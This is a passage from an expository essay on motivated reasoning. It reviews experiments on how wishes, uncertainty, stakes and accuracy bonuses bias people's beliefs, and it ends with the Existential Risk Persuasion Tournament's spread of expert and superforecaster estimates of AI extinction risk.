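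Participants nevertheless trusted messages more when they suited their politics, on topics that included immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. Prior beliefs can't easily explain this if people reported their medians correctly. But someone who says 6 and suspects 8 has a good reason to trust a message saying that the answer is higher than 6. The messages are also artificial, since newspapers don't usually tell readers that their best guess is too low.

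Another method compares what people would conclude from hypothetical information with what they conclude when the information is real. In a 2024 experiment by Lilley and Wheaton, which Little and Nunnari describe, people changed their beliefs less in response to a fact than to the same information posed as a hypothetical, particularly when it was unfavorable. The runner could use this method by writing down, before she sees her scan results, what she would conclude from each possible finding.

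Little and Nunnari's experiments rely on the order of the evidence. If each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some number, the result is the same in any order. But if one piece makes people want a particular conclusion, it can bias only how they read the evidence that comes after it. People who see that piece first should therefore end up with different beliefs from people who see it last, even though everyone has seen the same evidence.

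In the first experiment, 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions. For each one, they saw politicians from one party endorsing it and politicians from the other opposing it, and read a reason for or against it. Their own party's endorsement affected their support more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. They also rated reasons about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale when the reasons agreed with their initial view. Whether they saw the endorsement before or after the reason made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that the endorsement had distorted how they read the reason. Without that comparison, the first two results might have passed for motivated reasoning.

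In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favor were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Beliefs began to diverge during the reading, which accounted for about half of the additional effect. Their memory for the information showed no clear bias.

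Wanting to win an argument therefore seems to affect how people read evidence, as it did in O'Brien's experiments with the homicide file. The null result for parties is harder to interpret. The propositions had supporters in both parties, so people may not have cared much which side their own party took. The method also can't detect a wish people had before the experiment began, like the runner's wish to race, because that wish is present whatever the order.

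Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that most scholars now agree that a successful test must manipulate what people want to be true, and argues that political research has yet to do this cleanly. It is easier outside politics, where an experimenter can toss a coin to decide who will lose money if a certain answer is true. The toss gives no information about the answer. The random assignment of partners and opponents in Klein and Kunda's trivia game worked in much the same way.

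Kunda's argument from parsimony is strong for the trivia game, where a critic would need a new assumption to explain why the roles made a difference. It is much weaker for the capital punishment study, because Lord and colleagues chose students for their opposing beliefs. A critic can explain the results with those beliefs alone, whereas a motivational explanation must also assume that the students wanted to reach a particular conclusion.

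### Considering the opposite

People can reduce the bias without knowing whether it comes from a wish or a belief. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to consider, at each step, whether they would have given the same ratings if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result.

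Asking the students to be unbiased did little. They still preferred the study they agreed with and still reported that their views had become stronger. Considering the opposite result largely removed both effects. In a second experiment, students had to find out about another person's personality. People doing this tend to look for evidence that confirms the description they start with. Considering the opposite again reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did.

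The illusion of objectivity may explain the difference. Someone who already thinks she is being fair sees nothing to change when an experimenter asks her to be fair, but a question about the opposite result gives her something specific to do. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that a similarly specific request, to give opposing reasons, lowered people's confidence. The students were probably not just trying to please the experimenters, because the request to be unbiased made the experimenters' wishes at least as obvious.

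The result also bears on the objection about prior beliefs. Nadia could honestly answer that she would have trusted the study less if it had found the opposite, and she could defend this with Bayes' rule. The students apparently did not think their ratings could be defended this way, since they gave different ones when they had to consider the question. They may have given up a reasonable suspicion along with an unreasonable one, and the experiment can't show whether wishes or expectations caused the bias.

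Later experiments extended the method to other errors. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked car experts to estimate the value of a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. The suggested price influenced the estimates less when the experts first had to say what might be wrong with that price. But in 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways a past event could have turned out differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. Thinking of ten was hard, and people seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the event was unlikely to have turned out any other way. If the runner tries to list ten reasons why her knee might be injured and gets stuck after four, she may end up more confident that it is fine than if she had stopped at two.

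## Experiments on how uncertainty widens what can be justified

If people believe only what they can justify, their wishes should influence their beliefs more when the relevant facts are uncertain. In 1995 the behavioral scientist Christopher Hsee studied a version of this idea that he called elastic justification. A person making a choice may face one factor that should decide it and another that is tempting but irrelevant to the task. She can't easily act on the tempting factor if she knows the relevant one exactly, but if she knows it only roughly, she can assume a value that makes the tempting choice look right.

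Suppose the runner wants to see whichever of two physiotherapists is better at diagnosing knees. The first is right 85 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. The second also has a reputation for letting people race, which tempts her, though she knows it shouldn't count. If she knows both figures, she has to pick the first. But if she knows only that the second is right between 70 and 90 percent of the time, she can tell herself he is probably near the top of that range, and book him.

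In Hsee's experiments, people were more likely to choose the tempting option when the relevant factor was uncertain. In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) found the same effect on judgments in two further studies and suggested that people were justifying their judgments to themselves.

Uncertainty can also be a legitimate reason to let a minor factor decide, since it is reasonable to pick the pleasanter of two equally good options. This reason doesn't apply to the runner if every value from 70 to 90 percent seems equally likely to her, because the second physiotherapist's expected accuracy is then still 80 percent, 5 points below the first's. To prefer him, she has to treat the upper half of the range as more likely than the lower half, and her only reason to do that is her wish.

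### Stretching a private figure

In 2002 Maurice Schweitzer and Hsee reported four experiments on what people tell others when they have private, uncertain information and a reason to distort it. For example, a landlord whose tenant asks what the heating costs might know from his bills that it costs between $90 and $110 a month, or that it costs between $50 and $150. If he cared only about what he could gain or lose by lying, and these were the same in both cases, he would quote the same low figure in each.

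In Schweitzer and Hsee's experiments, by contrast, the uncertainty of people's information limited the figures they reported, even though the costs and benefits of misreporting stayed the same. In the statistical analysis, people's sense of what they could justify accounted for this link. This second finding is less secure, because someone who has already stretched a figure has a motive to think the stretch was justifiable.

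These experiments measured what people reported, which may differ from what they believed. A landlord who says $60 may privately expect $100. But if the consequences of misreporting were the same, fear of exposure can't explain why people with vaguer information stretched their figures further. Schweitzer and Hsee explain it by people's need to justify the figure to themselves. If people need to justify even a figure they may not believe, they probably also need to justify one they do, so the results still bear on Kunda's theory.

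Paying people for accurate reports does not ensure that they report what they believe. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) points out that standard payment schemes assume money is worth the same to a person whatever turns out to be true. This may be false if the person has a stake in the answer. The payment can then make it rational for someone with a sound belief to give a distorted report.

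### Vague feedback

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), studied what people conclude about themselves, which is closer to belief. In four experiments, participants did a dot-tracking task as quickly as they could. The researchers told them that going fast indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. Someone who speeds up to look clever learns nothing about her intelligence from her speed. To take pride in the result, she has to overlook that she produced it deliberately.

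Participants deceived themselves in this way when the feedback on their performance used vague terms, but not when it gave precise values. Sloman and colleagues had predicted this because vagueness lets a person regard her speed as something she observed about herself rather than something she caused. How much the feedback revealed about the trait made no difference. But comparing vague with precise feedback can't show whether self-deception grows steadily as feedback gets vaguer or appears all at once.

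Penn State's *Fool yourself* describes a similar effect in research by Sara Dommer, who studies marketing. In one study, 288 students entered three days of meals into a food-tracking app that offered five calorie values for each item. For three pancakes with butter, the values ran from 300 to 560. Students without exact calorie counts entered fewer calories than students who had them, although they could have averaged the five options. Dommer sees this as unconscious cheating to feel healthier. Ignorance may partly explain the result, since a student who doesn't know how many calories butter contains could honestly choose a low value. Testing a group with a reason to want high totals would help separate the two explanations.

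In another of Dommer's studies, uncertainty had the opposite effect. She gave 231 people a financial literacy test that some could cheat on. About half first read that most American adults can't pass a basic test of this kind, and those who read it cheated less. Dommer attributes this to people wanting an accurate measure of their ability when they doubted it. The statement may also have made a low score less embarrassing. If Dommer is right, uncertainty gives people more room for a flattering answer but can also strengthen their accuracy goal, at least when someone draws their attention to the uncertainty.

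### Traits that people define for themselves

People can also be uncertain about what a question means. In 1989 Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that people rated themselves above average mostly on traits they could define for themselves. Nearly everyone can think of a way in which they are sensitive, but someone who is always late will struggle to think of a way in which they are punctual. *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers* (2022) cites this study and a 1981 study by Felson as evidence that people are more overconfident about an ability when its definition is more ambiguous or subjective.

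Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) called self-serving definitions of success crucial to inflated self-views. They mention a survey in which 94 percent of college professors said they did above-average work, which they say "cannot possibly be true." It could be close to true if the professors used different standards. Suppose one lectures best, another publishes most and a third takes the most trouble over students. If each defines good work by that strength, all three can correctly say they are above average.

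They may not even have chosen their definitions to flatter themselves. A professor who sincerely thinks teaching matters most will spend more time on it, and so will probably do well by that standard.

Logg, Haran and Moore (2018), in *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, tested how much of this effect comes from motivation. Motivation inflated people's beliefs that they were better than average. But the bias shrank or disappeared when the researchers clarified the standard of assessment in one experiment and the definition of the trait in two others. The difficulty of a task, or of having a trait, affected self-assessments more consistently than motivation did. Logg and colleagues conclude that people mostly define vague traits in their own ways, and that earlier research may have exaggerated the role of motivation by relying on such traits.

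On this view, vagueness lets people pick a convenient question, which they may then answer fairly accurately. A clear definition should therefore remove much of the disagreement. It would do less to reduce disagreement that comes from uncertain facts, because people who agree on what they are estimating can still defend different estimates.

### Two ranges with the same midpoint

Suppose two people are estimating the same percentage. Each has a plausible range, the set of values they could defend to themselves. The first person's range is 45 to 55 and the second's is 20 to 80. Each thinks every value within their range is equally likely, so an honest best estimate is 50 for both.

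Now suppose both want the answer to be high, and each reports the value nine tenths of the way up the range:

45 + 0.9 × (55 − 45) = 54

20 + 0.9 × (80 − 20) = 74

Both have moved equally far relative to their uncertainty, since each would still allow a one in ten chance that the true value is higher. But the first has moved 4 points and the second 24. If people shift by a fixed fraction of their plausible range, a range six times as wide produces a shift six times as large.

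Experiments by Hsee and by Sloman and colleagues support the general direction of this inference, but they don't establish the fraction or show that it stays the same as the range widens.

### Farmers, bakers and the price of wheat

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested more directly whether shifts grow with uncertainty. At Oxford, 145 students looked at 12 charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day, which would be between £4,000 and £16,000. They were randomly assigned to be Farmers, who earned more if the price was high, or Bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy, but a larger bonus did not detectably shrink the bias.

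On average, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, excluding 13 students who later admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their best guess. Including them reduces the difference to £390. Hedging could explain the drop. A cautious Farmer might report a price below her true estimate so that she would collect the bonus if the wheat earned her little. The measured difference would then understate the bias in belief.

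Students also rated their confidence in each prediction. Farmers' and Bakers' predictions differed by £635 on the six charts that inspired the least confidence and by £269 on the other six. When Mayraz sorted the charts by how much predictions varied within each group, the differences were £677 and £227. Every student saw all 12 charts, so the gap was not larger on the more uncertain charts because different people saw them. But Mayraz selected the charts from real price histories rather than varying only their uncertainty, so they may have differed in other ways. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) also found more wishful thinking when signals were more ambiguous.

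Mayraz proposes a rule for how the bias grows. A wish multiplies the weight that a person gives each possible value, and the multiplier increases with how much she would gain if that value were true. For a bell-shaped distribution of beliefs, this moves the average by

shift = ψ × κ × σ²

where ψ is the person's optimism, κ is how much her payoff changes with the price, and σ² is the variance, a measure of spread. Doubling the width of a distribution quadruples its variance, so by this rule, doubling a person's uncertainty quadruples the shift.

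The same weighting shifts the average more in the wide range above than in the narrow one. Suppose a mild wish gives each value 5 percent more weight than the value one point below it. The top of the narrow range then has 1.6 times the weight of the bottom, while the top of the wide range has about 19 times. The first person's average rises to about 50.4, and the second's to about 63. A wish strong enough to raise the first person's average to 54 would raise the second's to 79. Neither average can go past the top of its range, so when the wish is strong, the shift is roughly proportional to the range's width.

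A model based on variance fitted the students' predictions better than one in which the bias was the same for every chart. But Mayraz did not compare it with a model based on width, and both models explained only about 2 percent of the variation in predictions that remained after allowing for differences between charts. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the bias grows with uncertainty, but does not show how fast it grows.

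It also suggests that nine tenths is much too high. If Farmers and Bakers moved equally far in opposite directions, a difference of £635 means each group moved by about £320. If they had done this by reporting the value nine tenths of the way up or down their plausible ranges, those ranges would have been only about £800 wide, which seems very narrow for a guess based on a price chart. The students probably shifted their guesses only a small part of the distance their ranges allowed.

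A wide range may also be little help to someone who can't think of a reason to prefer one end of it, which Kunda suspected was true of the men in the dating study. By contrast, Mayraz's students had a price history to interpret, and Dommer's had five calorie values to choose from.

### Choosing how wide a range to claim

The pattern reversed when Mayraz compared people instead of charts. The bias was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident. It was also larger among students who thought that market prices are predictable, at £613 compared with £292. Neither difference quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Mayraz used these comparisons to answer the objection that students considered the task hopeless and named a price they liked. If they had, the least confident should have been the most biased. He suggests that overconfidence is itself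 a form of wishful thinking.

If so, a person's stated range is a poor guide to how far a wish could have moved her answer, because the wish may have affected the range too. Suppose the evidence supports any value from 20 to 80, but someone who wants a high answer dismisses everything below 60. She claims a range of 60 to 80 and reports 78. Her answer is only 8 points above the middle of her own range, but 28 above the middle of the range the evidence supports.

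People can also overstate their uncertainty. Someone whose evidence supports only a range of 45 to 55 can call the matter very hard to judge, widen the range to 20 to 80, and report 74. The wider range is still centered on 50, and admitting doubt sounds modest, so a listener may not think to ask why she is so uncertain. The runner could do the same with a scan that shows a minor strain, by insisting that knee scans are notoriously unreliable.

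## Shock and loss experiments on ambiguity, stakes and bonuses

Under Mayraz's rule, people's estimates shift further toward what they wish were true when they are more uncertain and when they have more to gain. Engelmann and colleagues separately varied uncertainty, stakes and the reward for being right in five experiments with 1,714 people. They mainly threatened participants with harm, rather than offering a gain as most earlier experiments had, to test whether fear encourages wishful thinking.

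In the first experiment, participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt meant a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds and which meant no shock. Their answers did not affect the shocks, but correct answers could earn them money, which gave them a reason to report what they saw.

Someone who dreads a shock wants to have seen the safe pattern. If that wish influences her judgment, she will mistake dangerous patterns for safe ones more often than the reverse. The researchers therefore measured the bias as accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on dangerous ones. A person who correctly identifies 80 percent of the safe patterns and 70 percent of the dangerous ones has a bias of 10 percentage points. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so neither a habit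 of answering "left" nor a prior belief about tilts would produce a bias on this measure.

The next three experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. Participants started with a sum and could lose part of it whenever a dangerous pattern appeared.

| Task | Possible harm | Participants | Bonus for accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one tilted pattern | Electric shock | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
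| Judge one tilted pattern | Loss of 10p or £5 | 221 | 10p or £8 | 16.5 points |
| Judge the general tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | 426 | 5p or £10 | 4.3 points |
| Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Loss of £1 | 407 | 5p or £10 | 8.5 points |

Across all participants in these four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 percent for harmless patterns and 69.8 percent for harmful ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the margin above chance was almost a third smaller for harmful patterns.

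The threat apparently pushed answers toward "safe" rather than simply making people see less well. Two of the experiments included trials without any possible loss, and accuracy on those trials was lower than on the harmless patterns but higher than on the harmful ones. If fear had only made people see less well, they should have been most accurate when they had nothing to fear.

Some participants might also have superstitiously felt that saying "safe" would keep them safe. When the researchers asked what caused the losses, 81 percent correctly answered that only the pattern did. Bias averaged 8.3 points among those who answered correctly and 9.7 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

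Participants' answers may still have differed from their beliefs. In the shock experiment, they also rated their confidence, and could earn more by rating it honestly. The bias in these ratings was about as large as in the answers. Hedging like that of Mayraz's cautious Farmers would only have made the bias look smaller.

### The trade-off in the formula

Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people trade comfort against accuracy. Believing that she is safe relieves a person's anxiety, but a distorted belief lowers her chance of the bonus and takes mental effort. The model gives the size of the bias as

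W = 2σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how strongly the person feels anxiety about what may happen (in Mayraz's rule, σ stood for the spread of the person's beliefs). q is the chance of harm after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the harm would be, and M is the prize for accuracy. The last term, λ, is the mental effort of distorting a belief, which is greater when the evidence is clearer.

The formula follows from comparing the benefit and cost of moving a belief by some distance d. The relief is σqZ × d, so it grows steadily. The expected loss on the prize is M × d² ÷ 2 and the mental cost is λ × d², so the first small step costs almost nothing and each further step costs more. The person stops when another step would cost as much as it relieves, which happens at

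d = σqZ ÷ (M + 2λ)

Her belief in the correct answer falls by d if that answer means danger and rises by d if it means safety. W is the difference between these two beliefs, which is 2d.

Suppose σqZ and M are both 1, in arbitrary units, and λ is 4.5 because the pattern is fairly clear. Then d is 0.1 and W is 0.2. If a participant's honest belief is 80 percent that the pattern tilts right, her belief falls to 70 percent when right is dangerous and rises to 90 percent when right is safe, so she answers "right" in both cases.

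With a blurrier pattern, λ might be only 1.5. Then d is 0.25 and W is 0.5. If her honest belief is 60 percent, she ends at 35 or 85 percent, so whether she answers "right" now depends on which tilt is dangerous.

Under the model, the bias should grow with ambiguity and the size of the harm, and shrink as the bonus rises. With the clear pattern, doubling the harm would widen the gap from 20 points to 40, while raising M from 1 to 11 would instead narrow it from 20 points to 10.

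### Blurry patterns

As predicted, the bias was larger when the patterns were more ambiguous in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest ones. When people judged one tilted pattern and could lose money, the bias was 9.2 points larger for hard patterns than for easy ones. The differences in the other two experiments were smaller but also statistically significant.

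This doesn't quite prove that people distort their beliefs more when the evidence is weak. Suppose fear always lowers a person's belief in danger by 10 points. A person who starts at 95 percent ends at 85 and still answers correctly, but one who starts at 55 ends at 45 and gets it wrong. The bias in answers would grow with ambiguity even though the bias in beliefs stayed the same. The confidence ratings help because they can show shifts too small to change an answer, and their results were much like those for accuracy. But only the 60 people in the shock experiment gave these ratings.

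Ambiguity about the accuracy of feedback seems to have a different effect. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki in which people received feedback bearing on their self-image. Their responses to good and bad news differed most when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and did not differ when its accuracy was ambiguous. People can see what they hope to see in a blurry pattern, but when they don't know whether to trust feedback, they may disregard all of it, including the good news.

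### Losses fifty times larger

When the possible loss rose from 10p to £5, average self-reported anxiety rose from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. But the threat of losing 10p already produced most of the bias, which grew by only about 2.7 points at £5, and that increase was not statistically significant.

In the formula, Z stands for how bad a loss is to the person, and a loss 50 times as bad makes the bias 50 times as large. But people presumably don't dread losing £5 fifty times as much as losing 10p. If their dread rose by about a fifth, as their ratings did, the formula would predict an increase of about 3 points, close to the increase in the data. This agreement is only weak support for the formula, because a five-point scale is crude and the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 6 points. Larger stakes may therefore have a modest effect,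 but not one proportional to the money.

Stakes might also affect probability estimates without wishful thinking. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that people misattribute their arousal, which can make them optimistic or pessimistic. People made a similar mistake in the bicycle experiment, when they took the effects of exercise for a reaction to their test results. But in 2016 de Molière and Harris could not replicate Vosgerau's findings, and their combined analysis favored no effect.

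### Bonuses two hundred times larger

The higher accuracy bonus was 20 times the lower one in the shock experiment, 80 times in the first experiment with money and 200 times in the other two. It did not significantly reduce the bias overall in any of them. In the first money experiment, the bias was 16.6 points with the small bonus and 17.0 with the large one. Engelmann and colleagues calculate that when a dangerous pattern appeared and the bonus was £8, the bias cost a participant an expected 87p, about what ten minutes' work paid on the platform where they recruited participants.

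Participants took longer to answer when the bonus was high and said they concentrated harder. But a person who has seen a pattern for 150 milliseconds can't see it any better by thinking about it afterwards, and in the first three experiments the extra effort did not make people detectably more accurate.

The researchers conclude that people do not weigh the benefits of a comforting belief against its material cost. The formula is also consistent with this result if the mental cost is far larger than the bonus. With λ at 50, for example, raising M from 0.05 to 10 reduces W by only 9 percent. In that case, people do weigh the bonus, but it is a small part of what restrains them.

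Participants in the dot task could improve their accuracy through effort, because they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. About 9 percent said they always counted, 38 percent sometimes and 53 percent never. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant bias, while those who never counted were right 73 percent of the time. The larger bonus reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did.

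Participants chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also made them less biased. The comparison between bonuses is more reliable because each person faced both, but the reduction in bias appeared only within a group that the researchers defined by what people said afterwards. The result still fits Kunda's view that an accuracy goal helps only people who have a better procedure available. It also resembles the accountability experiments, where the instruction helped only if it came before the evidence.

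Earlier research on bonuses had mixed results. Simmons and Massey found in 2012 that offering football fans up to $50 for accuracy did not correct their overoptimism about their team. Zimmermann found in 2020 that incentives could reduce motivated biases in recall. Perhaps the results differ because people can search their memories more thoroughly if they try, while a fan who already knows the teams' records can learn little more before the match.

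Searching longer can also give people more chances to find evidence for what they want to believe. In *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty* (2026), Strueder, Looi and colleagues had people predict the color of a randomly chosen square in a grid. Some saw the whole grid, and others had to uncover squares. Those who searched tended to uncover evidence for the color they preferred, as Kunda's theory would suggest, but their predictions were no more biased overall than those of people who saw everything. The bias was smaller among people who searched for longer, but that may be because people who found encouraging squares early stopped there. Two follow-up studies suggest that such selective stopping could be part of the explanation.

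### Rising cost or hard edge

Engelmann and colleagues proposed a second model to fit the results better. In this model, distorting a belief takes no mental effort up to a certain point and is impossible beyond it. Clearer evidence moves that point closer to the undistorted belief. The limit works like the edge of the range of beliefs that the evidence makes plausible.

The two models differ most when stakes are high. The table compares them for a prize of M = 1. The rising-cost model uses λ = 4.5, as in the clear-pattern example, and the hard-edge model allows beliefs up to 10 percentage points above or below the honest belief.

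| Stakes (σqZ) | Bias with a rising cost | Bias with a hard edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 point | 10 points |
| 1 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 40 points | 20 points |
| 4 | 80 points | 20 points |

With a hard limit, fairly small stakes are enough to move a person to it, and larger stakes move her no further. A larger bonus has an effect only if it is large enough to stop her before she reaches the limit. In this example, with stakes of 1, the bonus would have to be more than ten times as large.

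This fits the data on losses and bonuses better, but it requires a strong assumption if people really are comparing benefits and costs. Anxiety about losing 10p would have to push a person's belief as far as the evidence permits, even when she could win £8 for a correct answer. The researchers suggest that the process may instead be nearly automatic, so that people see the safe pattern whenever the evidence permits, without weighing benefits and costs. A bonus could then help only by getting them to collect clearer evidence.

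Melnikoff and Strohminger (2024) proposed another account without a trade-off. They argued that people treat unexpectedly good or bad feelings as information, so their beliefs can follow their wishes while still obeying Bayes' rule. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) reanalyzed the data after adding back the participants excluded for failing attention checks. The results of the first three experiments held up, but Borghi and Shankar could not fully reproduce the rest because some data and code were missing. If people do use feelings as evidence, feelings should count for more when other evidence is weak, which would also explain the larger bias for blurry patterns.

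The experiments can't establish that the edge is a strict limit. The results would look much the same if bias became much harder to sustain very quickly near some point, or if dread hardly increased once a loss was large enough to notice. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need to test many sizes of loss, starting well below 10p, and measure accurately how much people dreaded each one. The bias should level off at the same loss as the dread if dread limits it, and at a smaller loss if the evidence does.

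If a belief gets gradually harder to hold the further it departs from the evidence, the runner will talk herself further into believing that her knee is sound when she has spent two years preparing for this marathon instead of one winter. If the evidence instead sets a fixed limit, she would already have reached it with only one winter's training to lose, and only a vaguer injury would let her go further.

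### When people hope for a gain

In the fifth experiment, Engelmann and colleagues gave 600 people the same prospects in two forms. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time a certain pattern appeared. The other started with nothing and gained 50p each time. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to end with about £8.

The first group showed a bias of about 14 points toward seeing the pattern that spared them a loss. The second group showed a pessimistic bias of about 5 points, recognizing patterns more accurately when they brought no gain. Caution may explain this bias, because a person who says "no gain" can still earn the accuracy bonus if she is right. The bias was small and no longer statistically significant among people who described themselves as willing to take risks.

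Earlier experiments, mostly on gains, had mixed results. Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks in 2019, and Barron found none in 2021. In 2022, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate the bias Mayraz had found in price predictions and found pessimism instead. Mayraz's wheat charts, discussed in the previous section, therefore support the claim that bias grows with uncertainty less strongly than the shock and loss experiments do.

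Two experiments from 2026 do find a bias toward attractive outcomes. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026) made some colors more desirable than others and had 147 people predict the color of a square drawn at random from a two-color grid. Desirability affected the predictions, and how much it did so depended on the strength of the evidence. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. People needed less evidence to predict the color they wanted, much as Gilovich's "Can I believe it?" implies, and they more readily took the evidence to favor that color.

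However, predicting a color differs from judging its probability. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review of many studies found that wishes influenced people's predictions, but not their confidence or probability estimates.

Qiao asked participants to estimate the probability that a computer had chosen urn X rather than urn Y. Participants saw the color of a ball drawn from the chosen urn but did not know which of two carts the urn came from. The carts held different mixtures of balls, so the same ball could be evidence for X if it came from one cart and for Y if it came from the other. In some rounds, participants earned more if the computer had chosen X. This bonus raised their average estimate for X by only 1.7 percentage points.

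Participants differed widely in how much the higher payment moved their estimates. More than 60 percent behaved roughly like Bayesians, averaging over both carts, and their estimates moved by 0.5 points. About 17 percent relied on whichever cart best explained the ball, and their estimates moved by 8.4 points.

Some made-up numbers show why a wish can have more effect on the second group. Suppose a purple ball appears:

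| Cart | Purple balls in X | Purple balls in Y | Probability of X, given a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Second | 30% | 90% | 25% |

If both urns and both carts were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a 50 percent probability of X. The second cart is a slightly better explanation for the ball, because 60 percent of its balls are purple on average, compared with 50 percent in the first. A person who relies only on the best explanation should therefore say 25 percent. But if hoping for X makes the first cart seem the better explanation, she will say 80 percent. The same hope would only slightly change the weights that someone averaging over both carts gives them.

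By this reasoning, the effect should be strongest when two explanations fit about equally well. Qiao's estimates were in that direction but not statistically significant. If the reasoning is right, a small bias could greatly change an estimate when people disagree about which analogy or theory to apply and each commits to one.

### From patterns to expert forecasts

The bias in the four main experiments ranged from 4 to 17 points, but the researchers warn that these figures are unlikely to predict the size of the effect in any particular application. The figures also measure how often people were right, so they don't justify adding or subtracting 8 points from an expert's probability estimate.

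Participants in the tilt experiments had no time to construct an argument. An expert may spend months on a forecast, which gives her more time both to correct a first impression and to find reasons for it. The experiments with dots and grids suggest that looking more carefully can reduce the bias, but participants in those experiments could find the answer by counting what was on the screen. Someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has nothing equivalent to count, and no one would be alive to collect a bonus for correctly predicting human extinction.

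The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A participant who faced a shock within seconds could do nothing about it, so the only comfort was to believe that it wasn't coming. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing whether the bias shrinks when people can act to prevent the harm. An expert who fears AI may believe that a high estimate will lead others to take precautions, and her career or reputation may depend on the danger being real or on its being exaggerated.

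People also differ in how they respond to the same threat. Bias on one half of each person's trials correlated at around 0.5 with bias on the other half, so the differences between people were fairly stable. Most leaned toward the comforting answer, but some leaned toward the frightening one. So even if experts as a group were somewhat too optimistic, a particular expert might not be.

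## The existential risk tournament and the spread of AI estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave experts and skilled forecasters four months to argue about threats to human survival, including AI. One of the organizers was Philip Tetlock, who had run many of the accountability experiments.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had predicted short-term events unusually well, and 80 were experts on AI or other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the organizers wanted to encourage both accurate predictions and explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

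Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts on such questions. This gave people a reason to learn how others think, but a person could win the prize and still be wrong about extinction. Even a prize for being right might not have removed bias, since raising the bonus made little difference in the shock and loss experiments.

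The participants gave these estimates for the period up to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI, lower quartile | 0.25% | close to 0% |
| Extinction caused by AI, median | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI, upper quartile | 12% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, median | 12% | 2.13% |

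The median expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. But the experts disagreed even more among themselves. A quarter of them estimated 12 percent or more and another quarter estimated 0.25 percent or less, a 48-fold difference. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) add in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the upper-quartile expert estimate was at least 100 times the lower-quartile superforecaster estimate.

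Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk that events would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, they point out that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be.

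People often test hypotheses by looking for confirming evidence even when they don't care about the answer, so such a search need not involve a wish. People who sincerely hold a theory in which the danger comes late would also show the contrast between short and long term. Someone who mostly talks to others who fear AI could overestimate how common that fear is without wanting it to be common.

### Eight weeks of argument

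Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for worrying about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It included 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, all of them safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls. On the calls they had to summarize each other's views, and they did this well.

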